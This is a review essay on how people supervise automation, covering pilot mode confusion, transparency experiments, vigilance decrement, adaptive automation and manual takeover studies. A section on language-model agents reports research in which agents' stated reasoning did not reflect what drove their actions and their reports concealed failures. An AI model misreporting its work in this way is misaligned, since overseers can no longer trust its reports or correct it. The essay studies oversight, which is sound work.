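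Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots who forgot were treating the computer like a human colleague, who would take a new altitude as an instruction to fly there. But experience made little difference in most of the unusual situations. This fits Bainbridge's premise that knowledge comes from use with feedback, since pilots in service hardly ever abort a take-off at 40 knots. Some pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

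The study is limited because the pilots only described the aborted take-off. In a real one, some might have noticed the throttles moving forward and held them back. The study also had no comparison group with better displays, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from the pilots' mental models and how much from the displays. The two probably reinforce each other, because a pilot who gets little feedback about the automation can't easily correct her mental model of it.

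### What each requirement adds

A supervisor who understands the agent can tell a fault from behaviour that is odd but correct. If a pilot using the 737's vertical-speed mode selects too steep a climb, the flight management system switches to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. The aircraft then stops climbing at the selected rate, which looks like a malfunction. Eleven of the 20 pilots could not say that this would happen. A pilot who doesn't know about the mode change may waste time looking for a fault or try to force the aircraft back into the unsafe climb.

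Prediction gives the supervisor something to compare events with, and time to act. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and the autopilot should start to level off at 9,700 feet. A pilot who expects this can see at 9,700 feet that it hasn't happened, 20 seconds sooner than a pilot who waits for an alert at 10,200 feet, when the aircraft is already too high. Prediction is especially useful when the sign of trouble is that something fails to happen. Eight pilots in the simulator engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

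Prediction also saves attention. Sarter and Woods point out that a pilot who knows when a mode change is due can look at the display then, rather than watch it all the time. Her knowledge corresponds to expectancy in the SEEV model, except that she knows when to look as well as how often.

A supervisor can use this knowledge to change the outcome by redirecting the agent. If she can't redirect it, foreseeing a problem helps her only if she takes over by hand.

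Researchers on human-robot teams have turned these needs into requirements for the machine. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* that people working together must be able to predict and direct one another, and that machines working with them should meet the same standard. An agent should make its goals, abilities and next actions obvious, and should signal when it is nearing its limits. Their example of an agent that fails to do this is an autopilot that masks the build-up of ice. A simple alarm only partly solves the problem, because a fixed threshold tends to trigger it too early or too late.

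Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, reduce the list to three requirements:

- *Observability*: others can see the relevant parts of an agent's status and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- *Predictability*: others can rely on its actions when they plan their own.
- *Directability*: others can influence what it does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

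Understanding, prediction and redirection are all meant to work in both directions, so a robot should also be able to warn its operator. Johnson and colleagues stress that designers should aim for only enough of each to do the job, because too much information can be as bad as too little.

These are properties of the machine and its interface, and they don't guarantee that the supervisor understands the machine. A display can show every active mode to a pilot who doesn't know what the modes do. The requirements can also conflict. Klein and colleagues note that an agent that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, and may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it in turn.

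The 737's approach mode is an example of an agent that is observable and predictable but hard to direct. Suppose the aircraft is descending towards the runway at 140 knots, and air traffic control orders an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft.

1. The display shows that the approach mode is active, and the pilot reads it correctly.
2. She correctly predicts that the aircraft will continue straight towards the runway.
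3. She needs to get out of the mode. Three methods work: pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, switching off both the autopilot and the flight directors (which display steering guidance), or retuning a radio.
4. She presses the approach button again, as six of the 20 pilots suggested, and nothing happens. She then tries a different vertical mode and a different heading mode, and neither works.

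If each attempt takes six seconds, the aircraft flies another 1.3 kilometres towards the conflict during each one. She could switch off the autopilot and fly the turn by hand, but then she would have to take over the whole task when she only wanted a new heading. Seven of the 20 pilots knew no working way out of the mode, and seven more mixed working methods with useless ones. One obvious exit button might have helped, whereas a better explanation of what the aircraft was doing would not have.

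In practice, several requirements are often missing at once. Johnson and colleagues describe a field study in which scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't see it carry out their commands, didn't know why it made some of its decisions, and had no authority over certain actions.

A supervisor must understand, predict and redirect even a very capable agent. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish how much a machine can do unaided from how much people allow it to do. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and they waste its abilities when they give it less, as NASA did when it had a large team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers. But even when freedom matches ability, a very capable machine can cause trouble if the people around it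 can't tell what it is doing. Bradshaw and colleagues use Woods's term "strong silent automation" for such machines.

### Experiments on transparency

An obvious remedy is to display more information about the agent. Jessie Chen, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a three-level model of transparency that roughly follows the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the agent's goals, current actions and plans. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it has considered. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is. For a survey drone, level 1 might read "flying to the north field", level 2 "because wind is rising and that field is most exposed", and level 3 "finishing in 12 minutes, with a 20% chance of having to turn back".

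Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, participants chose better between the plans and trusted the agent more. Their workload and response time did not rise significantly.

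Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 review of 17 experiments, published in the journal *Human Factors*. Transparency showed promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised it.

A more recent Army experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators perform several cockpit-like tasks at once, while a computer estimated their workload and automated a task when the workload seemed too high. The experiment varied whether the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and whether the aviator or the computer decided to hand over a task. Each aviator worked under all four combinations.

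The transparent display increased workload (p = 0.002) and made the aviators worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system. They understood the situation and predicted its development better with the opaque display (p = 0.005). Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.098). Letting the aviators choose whether to hand over a task preserved their understanding across handovers and improved their trust. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handovers. Vogl and colleagues recommend making this the default and showing explanations on demand or in selected phases of flight.

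The experiments may conflict largely because their participants had different tasks. Mercado's participants had to decide whether the agent's plan was right, and the extra information helped them decide. The Army aviators had to watch several tasks at once, and an explanation of why the computer had taken one over didn't help them with the rest. Looking at it used up time they needed for those tasks, as Senders's calculation would predict. This interpretation comes from comparing different studies, and 24 people and one display design are not enough to show that transparency generally harms busy operators. A direct test would vary both the number of competing tasks and whether the explanation is relevant to a decision.

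Bainbridge raised another possible drawback of displays that make everything clear at a glance. People remember information better when they have had to think about what it means, so an operator who uses such a display may react quickly but learn little about the process. She may then be worse off in an emergency that the display doesn't cover. This drawback appears only over time, so experiments that last a few hours can't detect it.

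### Can a track record replace understanding?

Most people ride in lifts without knowing how they work, because lifts very rarely fail. Someone might argue that a supervisor can treat an agent the same way, and that thousands of successful runs are better evidence than her own idea of how it works. The argument has some merit, because mental models are often wrong, as the pilots' were, and a record of results doesn't depend on them.

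A supervisor can also use an agent's record to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 10,000 runs without a failure she can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. An agent that does 1,000 runs a day would then fail at most about once every three days on average, and she can use that figure to decide how often to check.

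The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that somebody would have noticed any failures. The first assumption fails in new situations. An agent that has correctly updated 10,000 customer records has no track record with a new database format, and the supervisor needs some understanding of the agent even to recognise that the format matters.

Agents also change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them that hold less well for AI agents. For instance, an agent that keeps a memory between sessions is not quite the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. Once in use, an agent may also pick tools or information sources that testers never examined. Richard and colleagues conclude that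 test results can still support narrow claims about a bounded set of tasks, but not broad claims about how the whole system will behave. They reviewed testing methods, so their evidence doesn't show how often test results have misled anyone.

A supervisor who knows how an agent works can reason about a case she has never seen. Her understanding is no guarantee against new kinds of failure, because people's mental models, like track records, are based on past cases. But a success rate doesn't help her diagnose a failure at all. A track record can justify delegating a task and checking it rarely, but it can't replace understanding once something has gone wrong, unless she can stop the agent and lose little by doing so. Lift passengers are in that position, because a lift that fails usually just stops and somebody else repairs it.

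### Agents built on language models

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to agents built on large language models. They argue that these agents are harder to oversee than earlier automation, and that current designs make the problem worse. This is a position paper that reviews other people's research and includes no new experiment.

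These agents are hard to predict because developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions they might take. A manual could describe every one of the 737's modes, even though they confused pilots. A developer can test a coding agent on many tasks and still not know how it will approach the next one.

Observability also changes. The supervisor of a language-model agent often has far more to read than a pilot, including the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and the results. The agent can produce this material faster than she can review it, and the material may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions and their reports concealed failures. A mode indicator can be obscure, but it normally comes directly from the state of the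 machine, whereas an agent's explanation is another output of the same model that produces its actions. The supervisor therefore needs to check the explanation against a record of what the agent did.

Redirection has arguably become easier. A programmer can interrupt a coding agent and tell it in ordinary language to do something else, without having to know, as a pilot might, that a particular mode requires a lower altitude first. She can often undo its actions too, except those that take effect outside her control, such as a payment or the release of private data. She has to predict those or approve them beforehand.

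The person's role has also become more mixed, because the user of an agent wants to get her own work done but also has to approve the agent's steps and judge whether they are safe. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They suggest that if a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries over plans that invite scrutiny. They call this a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

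Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence they cite is suggestive but indirect. It consists of brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a language model, studies of overreliance, and developers' reports of losing touch with their code. The essay writers were using AI to do a task, which is different from supervising an agent. This evidence better supports Bainbridge's original point that people lose skills they stop practising. Supervisors who regularly do some of the work unaided might keep their skills.

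Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, along with many changes to agents and workplaces. A reviewer could record her own judgement before seeing the agent's. The agent could stop for verification before consequential actions, and present related changes together instead of asking about each one. Managers could plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry some of that risk, although reviewers might accept them if told about the practice in advance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike features that reduce overreliance.

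They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Perhaps a better reply is that users may well learn how one agent behaves, but developers replace it within months and the next one may fail differently. To the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, they answer that tools are necessary but that explanations can be wrong or encourage unwarranted trust. The mixed results of experiments on transparency make this answer plausible, but it doesn't show that their own remedies would do better. Few researchers have tested those remedies on people supervising agents.

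### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties. It requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The classification depends mainly on a system's use, so an agent is not high-risk just because it acts without step-by-step commands. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

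These duties cover understanding and redirection fairly well, but prediction much less well. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, but Article 14 does not explicitly require the system to show what it is about to do. An overseer may therefore learn of an action only after it has taken effect, when a stop button is of little use. Mitchell and colleagues also complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do, but give little attention to whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

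Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

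## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

Bainbridge's claim that people cannot keep up a watch for rare failures rested on laboratory work that grew out of a 1943 commission, when the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then built a simplified version of their job. Later researchers had people watch automation instead of a radar, often while doing other work, and recorded their eye movements, brain activity and mind-wandering.

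### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's observers watched a pointer move round a plain white face in small jumps, about one a second. At irregular intervals it made a double jump, which they had to report. Each two-hour session had 12 double jumps per half hour, so fewer than one movement in a hundred was a signal. Detection fell by about ten percentage points after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most later studies found a similar curve.

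Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so resolving to concentrate harder probably won't help a supervisor much either.

An observer may detect fewer signals because she has become worse at telling them from ordinary movements, because she wants more evidence before she reports one, or because she has stopped looking. Signal detection theory tries to separate these causes by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Its measure of sensitivity is

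d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals she reports, F is the share of non-signals she reports by mistake, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here is how an invented fall in detection from 80% to 70% might look in each case:

| | Signals detected (H) | False alarms (F) | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| She demands more evidence | 70% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
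| She discriminates less well | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| She looks away an eighth of the time | 70% | 4.4% | 2.2 |

The last two rows are very hard to tell apart in practice, especially because observers in many of these studies make few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate give this as one reason to doubt reported losses of sensitivity.

The evidence on whether observers lose sensitivity has conflicted from the start. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity in a version of the clock task. Some researchers suggested that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a more recent study that found more caution, less sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies using the same method confirmed the increases in caution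 and lapses but not the loss of sensitivity.

An observer who finds that signals are rarer than she expected is right to be more cautious and demand stronger evidence, because otherwise a larger share of her reports would be false. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which the share of trials with a signal varied between 2% and 36%. People reported more signals when signals were common, but they also gave more false alarms. A supervisor whose automation rarely fails may therefore dismiss a faint sign of trouble that she would have reported on a less reliable system.

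### Underload or hard work?

Psychologists disagree about why people lapse or become more cautious. Some think watching demands so little that attention drifts to other things, such as dinner or the journey home (the underload account). Others think watching is hard because it requires continuous effort, which uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them (the depletion account).

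Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for the depletion account in 2008. They pointed out that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding and feel more stressed afterwards, and that blood flow in the brain declines along with detection. The account also fits reports that sensitivity falls more when events come quickly, since judging each event takes some effort. If people were able to attend but weren't trying, Mackworth's exhortations should have helped.

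His telephone call is harder for the depletion account to explain, because answering a telephone interrupts the task but gives little rest. Klein and Feltmate also describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. That seems very little time to recover from exhaustion, though perhaps enough to return wandering attention to the task.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a simulator study in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked pilots about their thoughts during an approach. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots tended to think about unrelated matters when they could have been planning ahead. Gouraud and colleagues accept that monitoring can be stressful and demanding, but argue that this doesn't explain why thoughts wander more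 under automation.

The two accounts may be right about different jobs. Gradual exhaustion seems more likely for someone watching Mackworth's clock, who has to judge a movement every second and can't safely look away. Drifting thoughts seem more likely for someone watching an autopilot, who may need to glance at it only every minute or so. Most supervisors of automation also have other work, which neither account covers.

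### Monitoring alongside other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added other tasks to the job of monitoring automation. Forty people took part in two experiments, each with four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. In the multi-task version, participants kept a drifting marker on target by hand and switched pumps to balance the fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed.

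The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation with varying reliability.

In *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), participants caught over 75% of malfunctions when they did all the engine monitoring themselves, but only about 32% of those that the automation missed. This comparison exaggerates the effect of trusting the automation, because participants backing it up had fewer malfunctions to catch, and part of the drop might come from that rarity. The comparison between constant and varying reliability is more convincing, because a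 system that alternates between two levels of reliability fails about as often as the two constant systems do on average.

Parasuraman and colleagues got their most informative result when they removed the tracking and fuel tasks. Participants who only had to watch the automation detected its failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or varied. If drowsiness had caused the poor monitoring, these participants should have monitored at least as poorly, because they had less to do and as much time to become bored.

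The more likely cause is that the tracking and fuel tasks competed for attention. A marker drifts off target within seconds if nobody corrects it, whereas an engine display that the automation is handling usually needs no action. People who learn this look at the display less often and so miss more of the failures that occur there. When reliability varies, they probably keep looking because they can't settle on how much to rely on the automation. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies that support this explanation, in which operators looked at the raw information less often when automation was handling a task than when they did it by hand.

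Whether looking less often counts as complacency depends on how often people should look, but either way, people with other tasks missed failures that they could easily detect when monitoring was their only task. A test of monitoring alone may therefore give designers far too favourable a result. Keeping a supervisor busy with work unrelated to the automation can also make her monitoring worse.

The single-task result doesn't rule out drowsiness or wandering thoughts in longer or quieter jobs. The sessions lasted half an hour, and failures were far more frequent than in a real cockpit.

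### Wandering thoughts and eye movements

If people stop attending because they trust the automation, their minds should wander more when it is reliable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested this with 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Each watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles for about 50 minutes on each of two days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 7% of cases on one day and 40% on the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about what they had been thinking about.

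In the first ten minutes, participants were thinking about something unrelated to the task in 30% of their reports. In the last ten minutes, this rose to 47%. In another 33%, they were thinking about the task in general, such as how well they were doing. They were focused on the drone in only about a fifth. Participants trusted the better autopilot more (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), but their minds didn't wander significantly more when they watched it.

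With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability. An autopilot that is wrong 7% of the time also isn't very reliable, and Gouraud and colleagues acknowledge that complacency may take longer than one session to develop. Still, the results suggest that time on the task affects mind wandering more than trust does, at least for novices in their first hour, which would mean that a supervisor's mind may wander even when she distrusts the machine.

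Participants' pupils were smaller and they blinked more often when their minds wandered, which is consistent with reduced attention. They also rated the task as less demanding at those moments. Their average rating of mental demand was only 1.8 out of 5, which fits poorly with the view that watching is always hard work.

This mind wandering didn't lead to many missed errors. Participants caught about 4.6 of the better autopilot's five errors and 23.4 of the worse one's 27. (The article assigns these figures to the opposite conditions, but participants couldn't have caught 23.4 of five errors.) An orange circle marked each coming collision, so participants probably didn't need to follow events closely. Gouraud and colleagues had not designed the experiment to measure performance, and the result might have been quite different without the circle.

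A supervisor's attention might weaken with time on task, but a supervisor may also disengage during a long wait between events, even early in a shift. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the two. Twelve people watched four flight readings that fluctuated constantly. Occasionally one reading changed by a larger amount, and the participants had to judge whether it changed in the same direction as the previous time. These larger changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the task took about 90 minutes.

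Participants responded more slowly after longer waits. The fitted slope implies a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest wait and the longest. During long waits, their eyes also moved less and rested longer on each spot. But as the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and each look became shorter. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, although this result depended on the statistical model.

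These patterns suggest that disengaging during a wait differs from becoming less alert over an hour and a half. But although participants showed signs of falling alertness, they didn't become slower or less accurate over the session, perhaps because they had a break halfway through. Ficarella and colleagues left out the roughly 10% of trials with no response, so their accuracy figures can't show whether there was a vigilance decrement, in which people miss more changes as time goes on.

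A computer program used the eye measurements to predict whether a participant's next response would be fast or slow. At best it was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to show a connection, but an alarm based on these predictions would be wrong almost half the time.

### Giving some of the work back

Parasuraman and his colleagues tested whether short spells of manual control, which Bainbridge recommended mainly to preserve skill, would also improve monitoring. In an experiment in Morrison's collection, 18 people without pilot training used the same flight simulator for nine ten-minute blocks. A control group had automated engine monitoring throughout. In a second group, everyone monitored the engines by hand for the fifth block and then returned the task to the automation. In a third, only people whose detection had been poor took over.

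During the first 40 minutes, all groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures. The two groups given the manual block detected about 62% after it. Experienced pilots also improved, from a higher starting point. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) report the same design and benefit in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

The improvement faded over the following blocks. In a further experiment, a second manual block half an hour after the first kept participants' detection above its earlier level. Switching people to manual control based on their individual performance worked no better than switching everyone at a fixed time. A fixed schedule is much easier to run, particularly in jobs where failures are too rare to show who is monitoring badly.

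Switching between manual and automated control too often can lower performance or demand more effort. When 24 people alternated between the two every ten minutes, their manual performance was no worse after the automated block than before it. But in another experiment, either the participant or the computer could hand over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, and performance fell as the number of switches rose. Preliminary results suggested that it fell less when people chose when to switch. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019), a survey of research, describes a study that switched control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but only by working harder.

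It isn't clear why a manual block helps. It might remind people what a malfunction looks like, or lead them to expect malfunctions more often, since by hand they see every one and not just those the automation misses. It might also help because it is a change of activity, like Mackworth's telephone call. The control groups carried on with automation, so the results don't show which explanation is right. A group that rested or did something unrelated for the ten minutes would help. Researchers felt that the experimental results lacked a strong psychological theory, so they later built a computer simulation of the effect, described in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*.

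A more ambitious approach is to return work when the supervisor's brain activity suggests that she is losing alertness. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested such a system on 14 professional air traffic controllers. Each supervised two 45-minute simulations based on traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each. In one simulation the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system worked as follows:

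1. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the controller's brain activity, and software converted it into a vigilance score between 0 (low) and 1 (high).
2. Every five minutes, the system reviewed the scores since the last review.
3. If vigilance had been mostly low, it reduced the automation. The controller then had to deal with conflicts and messages by hand, and answer questions about the traffic.
4. In this mode, an eye tracker also checked which aircraft the controller had looked at. The display highlighted any that had flown 1.5 nautical miles without a look, which takes 30 seconds at 180 knots.
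5. If vigilance had recovered by a later review, full automation returned.

The average vigilance score rose from 0.42 with fixed automation to 0.51 with the adaptive system. The share of time that the software classed as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. Di Flumeri and colleagues conclude that the adaptive system kept controllers more involved, and say that gaze, performance and questionnaire data support this.

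The participants were professionals and the traffic was realistic, which is unusual in this research. But the brain scores are weak evidence that the controllers supervised better, because the system used the same scores to decide when to give them work. People who are busy handling aircraft and answering questions will probably show more active brain signals whether or not they notice more failures.

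The calibration has a similar problem. The software learned to recognise high vigilance from the first five minutes of a quiet 15-minute session, when the controllers were answering two questions, and low vigilance from the last five. It may therefore have learned partly to detect whether somebody had recently asked the controllers a question.

The experiment also lacked a group that received the same extra work on a fixed schedule, so it can't show that measuring brain activity adds any benefit beyond giving controllers periodic work. That comparison is the obvious next step, because a fixed manual block worked as well as a performance-based one in the earlier experiments.

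### Do experimenters create the decrement?

In 2013 the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the tasks that experimenters impose. He called it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. People can attend for hours to a film or game they have chosen and care about, but observers in a vigilance experiment have to watch a dull display for no purpose of their own and cannot explore or change it.

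Some of Mackworth's findings support Hancock. If a telephone call or feedback on performance can remove the decline, it can't be a fixed limit of the nervous system. Ficarella and colleagues found no decline in response times, which also shows that a long, monotonous task doesn't always produce one.

One reply is that the problem arose outside the laboratory. Radar operators were missing submarines before Mackworth built his clock, even though they had good reason to care. Researchers have since found the vigilance decrement in tasks modelled on cyber defence, semi-automated trains and industrial process control. These are still experiments with imposed tasks, but employers impose the same sort of tasks on real supervisors, who usually can't choose what to watch or leave when they get bored.

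Hancock would probably accept much of this, since he also blames the growth of automation for the problem's persistence. The disagreement would then be mainly about the remedy. If the decrement is a limit of human attention, employers should shorten shifts and add breaks. If it comes from the design of the task, designers should change the supervisor's job or not create it at all. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* found that fewer than about 5% of the studies it surveyed recommended that last option, avoiding the supervisory role.

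### From volunteers to working operators

Many of these experiments used people with no experience of the job. The figures in Morrison's collection suggest that inexperience affects the size of the result more than its direction. Under automation, detection fell from 75% to 32% among people without pilot training, and from about 70% to 55% among eight experienced pilots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It would still be a mistake to apply the novices' 32% to an airline crew.

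Short sessions could bias the results either way. Somebody who has used a system for thousands of hours without a failure may check it much less often than a volunteer who first used it that morning. But she may also know which readings matter, follow a checking procedure, and care more about the outcome. An experiment of an hour or two can't show which of these differences matters more.

Laboratory experiments differ most from real conditions in their failure rates. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours of use, and say that their operators tend to trust them too much. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022), the simulated autopilot was wrong in 40% of cases because the researchers needed enough errors to analyse people's brain responses to them.

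Experimenters have a good statistical reason to stage many failures per participant. A researcher who wants failures to be rare and stages only one per participant needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that detection falls from 70% to 50%. The main experiments described here each had between 12 and 40 people in total, and could only work because each person faced many failures.

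Participants in these experiments probably notice failures better than real supervisors would, because the failures are frequent enough that participants learn to expect them. In 2007 Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitored an automated system less well as its reliability increased. But other researchers have found that people adjust their checking quite well to a system's reliability, so nobody can safely extend the trend to a failure that occurs once in a career.

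## Experiments on taking back manual control

A supervisor who notices that the automation has failed then has to resume a task that she may not have done by hand for minutes or, in some jobs, months. Experimenters study this return to manual control by letting the automation work well for a while, then making it fail or hand the task back, and recording what people do next.

### The steps of a takeover

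Consider a driver who is reading her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway. The car detects a closed lane ahead and sounds a warning. To take over properly, she has to complete six steps:

1. **Noticing:** she hears the warning and realises that she has to act.
2. **Looking back:** she looks up from the phone to the road.
3. **Rebuilding the picture:** she works out which lane is closed, how fast she is going and where the other cars are.
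4. **Deciding:** she chooses between braking and changing lanes.
5. **Acting:** she takes the wheel and begins the manoeuvre.
6. **Steadying:** she corrects her steering until the car follows a smooth path again.

The steps can overlap or change order. Many drivers probably grab the wheel before they know what is wrong, so a stopwatch that stops when their hands touch it will miss most of the thinking. The common measures cover different steps:

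| Measure | Steps it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures detected | Noticing | Whether the person knows what to do |
| Time until the eyes return to the road | Noticing, looking back | Whether she understands what she sees |
| Questions about the situation | Rebuilding the picture | Whether she can act on her answers |
| Time to make the first decision after a failure | Rebuilding the picture, deciding | How well she handles the controls |
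| Time until she first brakes or steers | Noticing to the start of acting | Whether she chose the right action |
| Variation in steering afterwards | Steadying | How long the earlier steps took |

A warning makes a failure much easier for the supervisor to notice. When automation fails silently, she has to discover the failure herself, which could take longer than the other five steps together. Takeover times from experiments with a warning are therefore a poor guide to how long she would need after a silent failure.

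### Slower decisions after a failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley, who had proposed the three-part definition of situation awareness, and Esin Kiris published an experiment on the thinking steps. Participants chose routes in a simulated car navigation task. They compared choosing without help with four levels of automation, in which an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed its choice, or acted alone (full automation).

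The expert system then failed, and participants had to choose for themselves. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, while intermediate levels of automation slowed people less. Participants who decided more slowly also had poorer situation awareness. Under full automation, people could report what was on the display about as well as anyone else, but they understood less of what it meant.

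Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must work out what each piece of information implies for the choice, whereas someone watching a computer choose can read the same information without doing so. Bainbridge had made a similar point about displays that require no thought. If this explanation is right, making information more visible won't help much, because participants had already seen it.

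Gouraud and colleagues describe a study by Willems and Truitt in which air traffic controllers who watched traffic passively were slower to answer questions about it and recalled less as traffic increased.

The kind of automation matters as well as the amount. Endsley and David Kaber compared ten levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a task that changed as people worked on it. Endsley summarises the results in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. In normal operation, people performed better when the computer carried out actions, but worse when it helped to generate strategies. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if the system had let them queue tasks in advance. This is a little surprising, because a person who queues tasks may have made every decision herself. However, she has had no reason to follow events since she made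 those decisions.

### The lumberjack effect

The "lumberjack effect" is Christopher Wickens's name for the idea that more automation helps while it works but makes a failure worse, just as a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for this pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

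τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose people score 80, 60 and 70 after failures of low, medium and high automation. Two of the three pairs show a lower score with more automation and one shows a higher score, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in automation made performance worse. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
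|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, including the last, since lower workload is a benefit. But individual experiments varied a lot. Of the nine that measured performance after a failure, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found essentially no trend and one found an improvement.

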